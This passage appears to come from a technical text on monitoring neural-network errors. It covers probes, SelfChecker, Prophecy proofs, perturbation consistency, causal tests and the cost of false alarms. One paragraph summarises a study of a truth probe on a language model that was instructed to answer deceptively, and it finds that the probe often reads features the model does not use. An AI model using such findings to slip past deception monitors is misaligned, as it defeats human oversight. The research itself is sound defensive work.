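*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives an even more striking example of a right answer hidden in the activations. Each prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, with long filler text after each assignment. The model must then name the first key's word. To make this harder, the filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, got only 20% of the prompts right. In 64% of its errors, it named another word from the list of about 50 possible answers.

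On these wrong-word errors, a linear probe on the last layer's activations recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, it recovered 39%. The probe did much worse on a second task, where the prompt gives the same key several words in turn and asks for the first one. There it recovered 35% and 12% at the same two distances.

Karim and colleagues also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones to see which parts of the network mattered. Across three families of models, late attention layers, which carry information from earlier in the text, tended to restore the right word, while the late processing layers between them tended to displace it. Kaya and colleagues found something similar in image networks, where later layers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

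The 74% figure covers only the model's errors, so it doesn't show that the probe should override the model. A probe that answers every prompt also replaces right answers. In this experiment, though, the model gets only about 200 of 1,000 prompts right, and the probe would recover about 380 of the wrong-word errors. Using the probe's answers would therefore increase the total number of right answers even if the probe got all 200 of those prompts wrong.

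If a model were right 95% of the time and its errors were of the same kind, only about 32 of 1,000 answers would name a wrong word, and the probe would recover about 24 of them. To break even, the probe would have to be right on at least 97.5% of the 950 answers that the model already gets right. The published results give the probe's accuracy only on errors, so a builder would have to measure its accuracy on correct answers before letting it replace the model's answers.

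Changing the prompt may be a better remedy than changing the answer. When Karim and colleagues restated the right assignment every 128 tokens, the model's accuracy at 256 tokens rose from 20% to 97%. They knew which assignment the question would ask about, information that a real system often lacks. But a system that can repeat the relevant facts close to the question needs neither a probe nor an override.

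## Checking a recommendation against the decision

Suppose a network labels a handwritten digit "1", and its monitor raises an alarm and recommends "7". Even without knowing the right answer, a builder can ask three questions about this disagreement:

- Do the monitor's own outputs agree with each other?
- Does the stored pattern for "7" really lead the network to answer "7"?
- Would the network still answer "1" if the image changed slightly?

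Each question needs its own test, and none of the tests uses the true label, so all of them can pass when both answers are wrong. For example, if the digit is really a 2, the monitor's outputs can still agree, the pattern can still lead to "7" every time, and the "1" can still stay the same after every small change.

### Agreement between the alarm and the recommendation

SelfChecker uses different combinations of layers for its alarm and its recommendation, so the two can contradict each other. Xiao and colleagues use the recommendation to check the alarm decision. Suppose the network classifies an image as "1". If the alarm layers vote against that answer but the recommendation is also "1", SelfChecker drops the alarm. If the alarm layers vote for it, SelfChecker still computes a recommendation, using layers and weights chosen on validation images that raised no alarm, and adds an alarm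 if the recommendation is a different class.

They measured the effect on ResNet-20:

| Dataset | Agreement check | Justified alarms | False alarms | Detection rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 402 | 323 | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 376 | 91 | 51.8% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 2,571 | 930 | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 2,468 | 493 | 81.0% | 83.4% |

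On Fashion-MNIST, the check removed 72% of the false alarms and 6% of the justified ones. On CIFAR-100, it removed 47% and 4%. Dropping alarms at random would have removed equal shares of both, so the agreement check clearly adds information. (These are net figures, because Xiao and colleagues don't count dropped and added alarms separately.)

The experiment doesn't compare the check with a simpler method, such as dropping the same number of alarms, starting with those where the network's softmax confidence is highest. That comparison would show which method removes more false alarms.

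Dropping an alarm when the monitor's recommendation matches the network's decision helps only if the system would otherwise discard the answer or send it to a person. It makes no difference if the system would replace the decision with the recommendation, since the two are the same.

The alarm and the recommendation also aren't independent, because both come from the same activations, density estimates and validation images. If an odd-looking 7 produces activations typical of a 1 in every layer, both will support the wrong answer.

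In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues reran SelfChecker on the only model in its published package, a ConvNet trained on CIFAR-10. The detection rate was 64.0%, compared with 61.9% in the original paper, and the false alarm rate was 3.0% instead of 2.0%. They call the differences minor, but false alarms rose from 164 to 239. They could only get the code to output totals, not individual alarms, which makes it hard for others to examine the images that triggered them.

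### Proving that a pattern leads to a class

A stored activation pattern for "7" summarizes past cases. It doesn't guarantee that the network will answer "7" whenever the pattern occurs, though researchers can sometimes prove that it will. Earlier proofs about neural networks mostly covered small neighborhoods around single reference images. Geng, Le and colleagues found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that these neighborhoods were too small to cover test images, and they proposed proving statements about activation patterns instead.

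*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules of the form "this pattern implies this class" and tries to prove them. The tool runs the network on labeled images and records the activations of one layer, either as exact values or as on/off patterns. It then trains a decision tree, which sorts the images by yes-or-no questions, such as whether neuron 4's activation is above 0.7. The tree learns to predict the network's answer if that answer is right, and a separate label if it is wrong. Each path through the tree that ends in a group of images with the same label becomes a rule. One rule might be that the network answers "1" if neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off.

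Prophecy next validates the rules on separate images. A rule's precision is the share of matching images that have the predicted label, and its recall is the share of images with that label that match the rule.

For the proof, Prophecy takes the rule for a class that matches the most training images. It records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every neuron in the layer across those images. These ranges form two boxes, one for pixels and one for neurons, like those of a box monitor. Prophecy then uses Marabou, a solver that searches for inputs that violate a given statement. To prove a rule for "5", Marabou has to show that no input inside both boxes gives any of the other nine digits a higher score than "5". *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that the solver can also write a certificate of its proof for a separate program to check, and that it did so for 113 of 180 test problems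 on aircraft collision avoidance.

If Marabou instead finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the claim and tries again with the digits that remain. It keeps the box for the pixels but fixes the layer's activations at the values from a single matching image. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. This last attempt always succeeds, but it covers only one image, so it proves no more than running the network once would. What a proved rule guarantees therefore depends on how far Prophecy narrowed the claim.

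Gopinath and colleagues give three example rules for an MNIST network:

| What the rule predicts | Layer | Matching training images | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct "5" | Last layer, 10 neurons | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| A correct "2" | Hidden layer, 32 neurons | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| A wrong answer | Hidden layer, 32 neurons | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Marabou proved the rule for "5" in 15 seconds without any narrowing. The rule uses the network's last layer, which has one neuron per digit, so the values are apparently the logits. It requires the value for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the values for every other digit except 9 to be below 1,779. The rule therefore comes close to restating that the network answers "5" when 5 has the highest score. Marabou only had to prove that 5 also scores higher than 9.

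The rule for "2" is a better test because it concerns a hidden layer. Marabou ruled out six of the other nine digits and timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The attempt took 20 minutes on a small network, and the rule matches fewer than one in five of the correctly classified 2s.

When the rule for wrong answers is used as an alarm, 80% of its alarms are correct (its precision), and it catches 30% of the errors. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 12 correct alarms, 3 false alarms and 40 errors in total. If those are the actual counts, the true precision could plausibly be between 52% and 96%.

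### What a proved rule can do for a monitor

The proofs establish what the network outputs, but not whether that output is correct. If the network classifies a sloppy 6 as a 5 and the activations fall inside the proved region, the proof guarantees the wrong answer. The rule's 100% precision on labeled test images is separate evidence that such cases are rare.

No solver can prove the rule for wrong answers, because the true label isn't part of the network. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to prove that a network's predictions of airfoil noise were within 0.192 of the true value. Nobody knows the true value for every possible input, so they replaced the claim with a weaker one, that the predictions stay within about the range seen in training.

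A fully proved rule can never justify replacing the network's answer with a different one. If a pattern provably leads the network to answer "7", the network can't answer "1" when that pattern occurs, because that input would be a counterexample to the rule.

Such a rule can still help confirm answers. If the network answers "7" and its activations match a proved rule for "7", the network reached that answer in a familiar way. If they match no rule, the monitor can raise an alarm. ("Counting what false alarms cost in use" covers an aircraft guard built from such rules.) To override answers, a builder needs patterns that predict the true label when the network is wrong, and only labeled data can show that a pattern does this.

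Pinconschi and colleagues used Prophecy as a monitor without any proofs. At each monitored layer, the input matches either a rule for right answers or a rule for wrong ones, and each match counts as one vote. Prophecy follows the majority and raises an alarm on a tie. They compared it with SelfChecker and with DeepInfer, which works backward through the network to derive conditions on the input. DeepInfer generally performed best, and SelfChecker appeared to use the most time and memory. Only Prophecy could handle both images and tabular data without modification. Gopinath and colleagues later made Prophecy's checks about 70% faster on average by querying the decision tree directly instead of searching a list of rules.

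They also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger network that matches images with captions, using pictures of cars and trucks. The published percentages don't seem to support their view that the resulting rules are promising. The best rule for right answers had a precision of 100% on the training images and 67% on the test images, where it matched 103 images and was right about 69 of them. But CLIP had classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, also 67%, so the rule did no better than picking test images at random. The best rule for wrong answers matched 11 images, of which 4 were wrong (36%, compared with 33% of all test images). Prophecy had 263,168 activation values per image and only 348 training images, so a decision tree could easily find thresholds that separated right answers from wrong ones by luck. A builder should compare a rule's precision with the share of right or wrong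 answers in the same test data.

### Why a flipped label implies a small margin

A builder can alter the image slightly and run the network again to see whether the answer changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) examines when this is worth the extra computation.

Let γ be the logit margin of the original image and Δ the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The label flips from class a to class b only if b catches up:

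z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a

Rearranging gives z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. The left side is at least γ, because γ is the gap between a and its closest rival. The right side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|, which is never more than √2 times the length of the whole list. A flip therefore requires

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2. If an alteration lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, ‖Δ‖ is 0.71 and the right side is 1, so the label can't flip. If both change by 1, the right side is 2 and the classes tie.

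The inequality may explain why testing for flips often adds little. A flip depends on the margin, which the network already provides, and on how far the logits move. Testing for flips can therefore improve error detection only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right answers that started with the same logits.

### A certificate that needs no labels

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify that an answer won't flip, without altering the new image at all. They apply six mild alterations (a rotation by two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression) to n calibration images. For each image, they calculate

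R = √2 × the largest ‖Δ‖ among the six alterations

They then use the conformal rule from "Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid" to set a threshold q, so that the probability of a new image's R exceeding q is at most β, the accepted risk. The system certifies an image if its margin exceeds q.

A certified image can flip only if its R is at least as large as its margin, which is above q. The chance that an image is certified and still flips is therefore at most β. The calibration images don't need labels, but they must come from the same source as the new images.

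Across 84 tests with a 5% risk limit, the certificate covered 23.2% of images on average. In the worst test, only 0.3% of images were certified and then flipped. Coverage varied widely, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs. The guarantee is weak when coverage is low, because it limits the share of all images that are certified and flip. If only 1.2% are certified, a 5% limit would allow every one of them to flip.

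Certified answers were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The certificate is a threshold on the logit margin, and the same threshold chosen for any other reason would select the same images, so this difference isn't new evidence of correctness.

### When consistency helps to find errors

Kalita and Singh's consistency score combines the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged with the average change in confidence. On unaltered test images, it was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of networks they tested. For convolutional networks with only the last layer retrained, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

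They expected this from the inequality. Among images with similar margins, the logits changed about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and the size of the change separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.515.

Averaging the network's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image was a better use of the extra computation than computing the consistency score. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.904 for the consistency score and 0.920 for the ordinary softmax confidence.

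Consistency did help on noisy images, where the networks were far too confident. With four kinds of added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blur alone was the most useful alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 versus 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterward was probably due to the noise.

But a builder would have to anticipate the noise. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined score on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise, adding consistency raised the AUROC by only 0.002. When the training data included other types of noise, the gain was 0.067. They didn't compare consistency with a simple measure of image noise, which would take much less computation.

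The other exception was adversarial images. For the smallest attack tested, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. Measuring how far the last hidden layer's activation vector moved under the same alterations worked even better than consistency, with an AUROC of 0.91. In a test with a stronger attack, an attacker who knew about the consistency score could lower its AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks then changed the network's answer, down from 98%.

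Builders should check how strongly each alteration affects their own data. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels less than the brightness adjustment did, but it flipped 21.7% of labels, compared with 2.8% for the brightness adjustment. On small retinal scans, the two-degree rotation changed nothing, so every image passed that test.

### Stable but wrong answers

On those retinal scans, from the OCTMNIST dataset, stability was a misleading sign of accuracy. A ResNet-18 classified only 62.9% of them correctly but kept its label under 91.3% of the alterations. It correctly classified just 12% of the scans with drusen, deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels for these scans were as stable as its other labels.

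This is partly because only 8% of the training images showed drusen, compared with a quarter of the test images. The network had learned to predict common conditions more often, and small alterations don't change that bias. When Kalita and Singh corrected the logits for the different class proportions, the average share of drusen scans recognized by all the retinal models in this experiment rose from 14% to 53%. The correction closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

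They then produced the same effect on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data. Afterward, the network recognized only 9% of birds and cats, but its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. The low accuracy would have shown up in a count of correct answers per class but not in any consistency check.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

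A stored pattern or a probe may pick up information that the network doesn't use in its decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. To find out whether the network uses the information, a builder has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

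Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps one activation vector for each, plus a summary vector that it uses to produce the final answer. They ran the network on two images with different numbers of shapes, copied selected activations from one run into the other, and let that run finish.

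In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single shape's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the patches did change the answer, even though the probe found only weak traces of the count in them. The probe could read the count from the summary vector by the middle layers, but swapping that vector affected the answer only in the final layers. A builder who chose the layer and position with the best probe accuracy could therefore end up monitoring activations that no longer affect the answer.

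The same gap appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features and made two lists, one of the features that mattered most to the probe and one of those that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

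The random features are an essential control because any disturbance can flip some answers. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses the same control for an image classifier. Removing the ten most influential concepts from CLIP's activations changed 16.9% of 5,000 answers, while removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%.

Influencing a model's answer doesn't make it more accurate. In one count by Tiwari and colleagues, 86 of 90 flipped answers went from "true" to "false", and the model's accuracy didn't improve.

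A feature can also matter for one output but not another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), removing or amplifying readable information about data quality did not change the network's estimate of a particle's direction. A causal test should therefore measure the output that the monitor is supposed to judge.

A failed swap can be misleading as well. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, worked with classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when identifying waterbirds. For each image, they made a copy without the cue. They then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time, and calculated

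share of the effect undone = (original logit − logit after the swap) / (original logit − logit without the cue)

If the logit for "waterbird" is 6 with water, 2 without it and 3 after the swap, the swap has undone 75% of the cue's effect. Swaps in early layers undid a large share of the effect. In 86% to 93% of the cases, this share later dropped and stayed low, with the drop typically coming 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The cue still influenced the answer after the drop, but its effect had spread to other locations. So if a swap changes nothing, a builder should try earlier layers and other positions before concluding that the network ignores the information.

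Wang and Lu also used these results to correct the classifier's answers. They trained a small module to choose a suitable layer for each image and fill in the activations as if the cue were absent, without changing the classifier. Accuracy on the hardest group of bird images rose from 75.8% to 93.8%. It reached 91.4% when they used the same layer for every image, so most of the gain came from removing the cue at a reasonable depth. Someone has to identify the misleading cue and mark its location in each image, so the method can't correct errors of unknown origin.

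A monitor doesn't always have to pass a causal test. A probe that reads the right answer from activations the network ignores can still be used to override the network's classifications if it is accurate enough on labeled data. The causal test matters if the builder wants to correct the network by editing its activations, or if the monitor is supposed to detect that the features behind a decision are missing.

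A builder could test the digit that the network classifies as "1" and the monitor classifies as "7" by replacing the monitored activations with those of a typical 7 and checking whether the logit for 7 overtakes the logit for 1. They should also try an equally large random change as a control. If only the first change produces a "7", the network uses the activation pattern as evidence for a 7, as the monitor does. Checking whether the digit is actually a 7 still requires its true label.

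## Counting what false alarms cost in use

People who respond to a monitor's alarms need to know how many to expect and what share will be justified. Both numbers depend on the network's error rate as well as on the monitor.

### From the error rate to alarm precision

Let e be the network's error rate, d the monitor's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. Of all answers, a share e × d are wrong and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − e) × f are right and raise one anyway. Therefore

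alarm precision = e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

SelfChecker's averages over ten image tests were a detection rate of 60.56% and a false alarm rate of 2.04%. With these rates, 10,000 answers would produce the following alarms:

| Network's error rate | Justified alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 606 | 184 | 77% |
| 1% | 61 | 202 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 204 | 3% |

As the network improves, justified alarms become much rarer but false alarms do not. If the network's error rate is 0.1%, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.06% of correct answers, or one in 1,650, for half of its alarms to be justified.

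The table assumes that the monitor's rates stay the same when the network gets better, which isn't always true. On one MNIST network that misclassified only 0.64% of images, SelfChecker's false alarm rate was 0.23% and its precision was 63%. The average rates would have implied a precision of 16%. A builder should therefore use rates measured on the network the monitor will be used with.

Those measurements also need enough test cases. Suppose the false alarm rate comes from the small test in "Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid", with two false alarms among 200 right answers. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and the monitor catches errors at SelfChecker's average rate, precision could be anywhere from 15% to 84%.

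### When a monitor is worse than none

Let M be the cost of a missed error and S the cost of stopping the system or referring the answer to a person. If the system stops at every alarm, the expected cost per answer is

e × (1 − d) × M + [e × d + (1 − e) × f] × S

The first term covers missed errors. The second covers all stops, because even a needless referral takes up someone's time. The part of the second term caused by needless stops is (1 − e) × f × S.

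Without a monitor, the cost is e × M. The monitor lowers it only if e × d × M is greater than the cost of all the stops, which simplifies to

alarm precision > S / M

If a referral costs a tenth as much as a missed error, a monitor lowers the total cost only when its precision is above 10%. A monitor with SelfChecker's average rates meets this threshold when the classifier's error rate is 1%. At an error rate of 0.1% it falls far short, and using it costs about two and a half times as much as having no monitor.

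The monitor also stops being the cheapest option if missed errors cost too much, because referring every answer to a person then costs less than trusting the ones that raise no alarm. At an error rate of 1%, about 0.41% of the answers without an alarm are wrong, and the monitor is the cheapest of the three options only if a missed error costs between 4.3 and 247 times as much as a stop. At an error rate of 0.1%, the range is from 35 to about 2,480.

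The penalty assigned to a stop has to include any danger the stop creates. A car that brakes for no reason on a highway may cause a collision, so a needless stop there needs its own, higher penalty.

Overriding needs a third price, W, for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. As in "Deciding whether the monitor may replace the answer", let r be the share of justified alarms on which the recommendation is right, and s the share of false alarms on which it differs from the network's answer. The expected cost per answer is then

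e × (1 − d × r) × M + (1 − e) × f × s × W

If W equals M, this gives the break-even rule from that section. If a wrong override does twice as much harm as a missed error, the recommendations have to be right twice as often. For ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, the required share of correct recommendations would rise from 24.2% to 48.4%, far above SelfChecker's 25.8%.

In the same example, overriding is rarely the best response to an alarm. SelfChecker flagged 467 answers, of which 376 were wrong before overriding and 370 were wrong afterward. If both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad, stopping is therefore better than overriding unless a stop is more than 79% as bad as a wrong answer.

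### SelfChecker in a simulated car

Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, two networks that steer a car from camera images. The recordings came from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a rival monitor, SelfOracle. SelfOracle learns to reconstruct images of normal driving and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new image poorly. It doesn't read the steering network's activations.

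Stocco and colleagues had the networks drive simulated tracks in changing light, rain, snow and fog, and logged each time the car hit something or left the road. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They labeled a window anomalous if it ended 50 frames before one of these failures, which left more than four seconds to react. They counted an alarm in a normal window as a false alarm.

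The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Network | Monitor | Justified alarms | False alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | SelfChecker | 114 | 376 | 93.4% | 4.56% | 23% |
| Chauffeur | SelfOracle | 99 | 393 | 81.2% | 4.77% | 20% |
| DAVE-2 | SelfChecker | 201 | 402 | 99.0% | 9.37% | 33% |
| DAVE-2 | SelfOracle | 156 | 313 | 76.9% | 7.29% | 33% |

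SelfChecker's detection rates are excellent, but on Chauffeur more than three out of four alarms were false. Only 122 of the 8,361 windows (1.5%) were anomalous, so even a fairly low false alarm rate produced many more false alarms than justified ones. The Chauffeur recordings last six to seven hours, so SelfChecker raised about one false alarm a minute, compared with about two a minute for DAVE-2.

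Without the check that compares the alarm with the recommendation, SelfChecker raised 116 justified alarms and 2,978 false ones on Chauffeur. The check removed 87% of the false alarms and only two of the justified ones.

Mishaps are much rarer in ordinary driving than in these simulations, which would lower precision, but false alarms should also be rarer when conditions are normal. Stocco and colleagues set one version of SelfOracle to a false alarm rate of 5% and measured 4.6% in normal conditions but 11.9% in the altered ones. A stricter setting of 1% lowered the measured rates to 0.2% and 5.2%. However, it also reduced the detection rate from 77% to 56%, and precision in the altered conditions rose only from 28% to 32%.

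The driving tests provide no evidence about overriding. Each window in the recordings is labeled only as normal or anomalous, so Xiao and colleagues couldn't test whether SelfChecker would have recommended a better steering angle.

### Checking every frame of a video

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames a minute. If a monitor checks every frame and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will raise about 18 false alarms a minute.

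The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only if several frames in a row look suspicious. If false alarms were independent across frames, three in a row would occur only about once in nine hours. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a false alarm on one frame will probably repeat on the next. If false alarms come in runs of ten frames, the 18 flagged frames a minute form about two runs, and a three-frame rule removes hardly any of them. Builders should therefore count false alarms per hour on continuous recordings instead of calculating them from the rate for single images.

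Waiting for several frames to agree also delays justified alarms. With a detection rate of 60% per frame and independent frames, a monitor takes fewer than two frames on average to flag an error once, but about nine to flag it three times in a row. At 30 frames a second, nine frames take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 10 meters. If the frames aren't independent, the monitor may miss the same error in every frame and never raise an alarm.

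SelfChecker analyzed 32 frames before raising an alarm in the driving tests. At the simulator's 10 to 12 frames a second, this takes about three seconds, during which a car at the top speed of 30 miles per hour travels about 40 meters.

Stocco and colleagues average SelfOracle's score over recent frames, so a single odd frame has little effect. They found that its predictions were only slightly worse six seconds before a mishap than shortly before it. They warn that this may be because the rain, fog or darkness on their tracks increased gradually. Other hazards appear suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars.

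### A guard that takes another picture

Sometimes a system can respond to an alarm by taking another reading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides airplanes along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the center line from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

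The guard consists of activation rules learned with Prophecy, the tool described in "Checking a recommendation against the decision". Păsăreanu and colleagues used 5,554 images to find combinations of neuron values that occurred only when TaxiNet was off by more than one meter or five degrees. One rule sets eight limits on neurons in the late layers. It matched 755 images, and TaxiNet made errors that large on all of them. If a new image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and reads the camera again. After ten discarded images in a row, it aborts.

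The guard discarded 1,983 of 11,108 other images, or 18%. TaxiNet had classified the plane's heading (straight, left or right) correctly on 840 of the discarded images. Some of those 840 may not be false alarms, because the estimated position could still have been wrong. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly on 76% of the images that passed, compared with 70% of all 11,108.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then calculated how this improvement affects the whole system. They divided the taxiway into five positions and replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. For example, when the plane is heading straight, TaxiNet classifies its heading as "straight" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%. With the guard, the figures are 72.7%, 25.0% and 2.3%. Simple rules describe how the controller reacts and how the plane then moves. Together, the table and rules form a Markov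 chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, so a program can calculate exactly how likely the plane is to end up in any state.

Two states count as failures, being more than 8 meters from the center line (off the taxiway) and being turned by more than 35 degrees. For a plane that starts on the center line and heads straight, the published model gives these probabilities over 29 moves:

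| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 25% | 13% |
| Aborts | Not possible | About 1 in a million |

The guard raised the accuracy of the heading by only six percentage points, but it lowered the total probability of failure from 46% to 27% because small improvements add up over many moves. A 27% chance of failure is still far too high for an airplane, but the result is a good argument for modeling the whole system as well as measuring the monitor's detection rate.

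The tiny abort probability, which Păsăreanu and colleagues regard as a sign that the fail-safe works well, is less convincing. They assume that every new image has the same 18% chance of being discarded, whatever happened to the previous one, which makes ten discarded images in a row almost impossible. But a picture taken a moment later shows the same taxiway in the same light, so it may be more likely to be discarded if the previous one was. If that chance were 80%, about half of all runs would end in an abort. A builder can measure the actual chance by taking repeated pictures from the same spots.

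The model also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate results for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For one state of the plane, counting only the four answers in the published excerpt, TaxiNet was right 91% of the time in bright conditions and 44% in dark ones. A monitor with SelfChecker's average rates would raise an alarm on about 7% of these answers in bright conditions and 35% in dark ones. Nearly all of the alarms in the dark would be justified, but a system that stopped at every alarm would make very little progress.

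### Setting safety gained against availability lost

The first section introduced safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost as simple shares of all inputs. Guerin and colleagues define them more generally, using one score for how safe a situation is and another for how much progress the system makes with its task:

- Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
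- Residual hazard is the average safety that a perfect network would achieve minus the average safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the average progress without the monitor minus the average progress with it.

The builder has to choose the two scores, and the choice can change the verdict completely. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians. Its monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether detected objects moved plausibly from frame to frame, and the car stopped at any alarm. They evaluated the same 53 drives in two ways:

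| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the errors by the first count, with a modest number of false alarms. It prevented half of the accidents (probably four out of eight) by the second count, but it also cut driving by 80% because a single alarm ended the drive. This monitor doesn't use activations, but any monitor whose alarms stop a vehicle has the same problem.

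False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a drone had to find an emergency landing site, and a monitor rejected sites that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected all of them, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by individual sites, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would have come down. Guerin and colleagues note that a monitor can even make the drone less safe when it rejects good sites.

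Random alarms catch some errors, so a monitor can have a positive safety gain even if it is no better than chance. Comparing its alarm precision with the network's error rate is a way to check, because random alarms are justified exactly as often as the network is wrong. In a third test, Guerin and colleagues used a monitor of internal activations on CIFAR-10 pictures, some with altered brightness. It had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154, so its precision was 32.5%. The network's error rate was also 32.5%, so the monitor was no better than chance at finding errors, which isn't obvious from the three measures.

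The same check is revealing for the runway monitors of Dario and colleagues. Their network erred on 20.2% of the ordinary test images:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Internal activations | 0.040 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 24% |

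Only the activation monitor was clearly better than chance. The safety gains of random alarms would nearly add up, so the nearly additive gains that Dario and colleagues emphasize don't show that the three monitors complement each other. When the check of image properties is added to the other two monitors, 18% of the additional alarms are justified, which matches the network's error rate on the images that the other two accept. On ordinary images, the check therefore only adds stops. It is useful for the heavily degraded images described earlier, so whether to include it depends on how often such images occur.

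When the activation monitor is added to the other two, 39% of the additional alarms are justified. By the rule for stops, adding it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a stop.

### How people respond to false alarms

The cost formula assumes that someone acts on every alarm. If people act on only half of them, a 60% detection rate is worth no more than a 30% one. Frequent false alarms can therefore do further harm by leading people to ignore correct alarms.

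Even one false alarm can worsen people's response to the next true one. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, had 80 people drive in a simulator that warned them three times of an approaching emergency vehicle. The first warning was false for half of the drivers, and the second was false for the other half. Drivers whose first warning was true delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.58 seconds on average, while those who had a false warning first delayed it by 8.45 seconds at their first true one. By the third warning, which was true for everyone, the difference had nearly disappeared (3.95 and 3.6 seconds).

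This suggests that a monitor's first alarms matter a lot, and that trust can recover. It doesn't show what happens after hundreds of false alarms, which is closer to what SelfChecker would produce in a day of driving.

Research on frequent false alarms is less consistent. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warnings once some were false alarms, whether the system's overall reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

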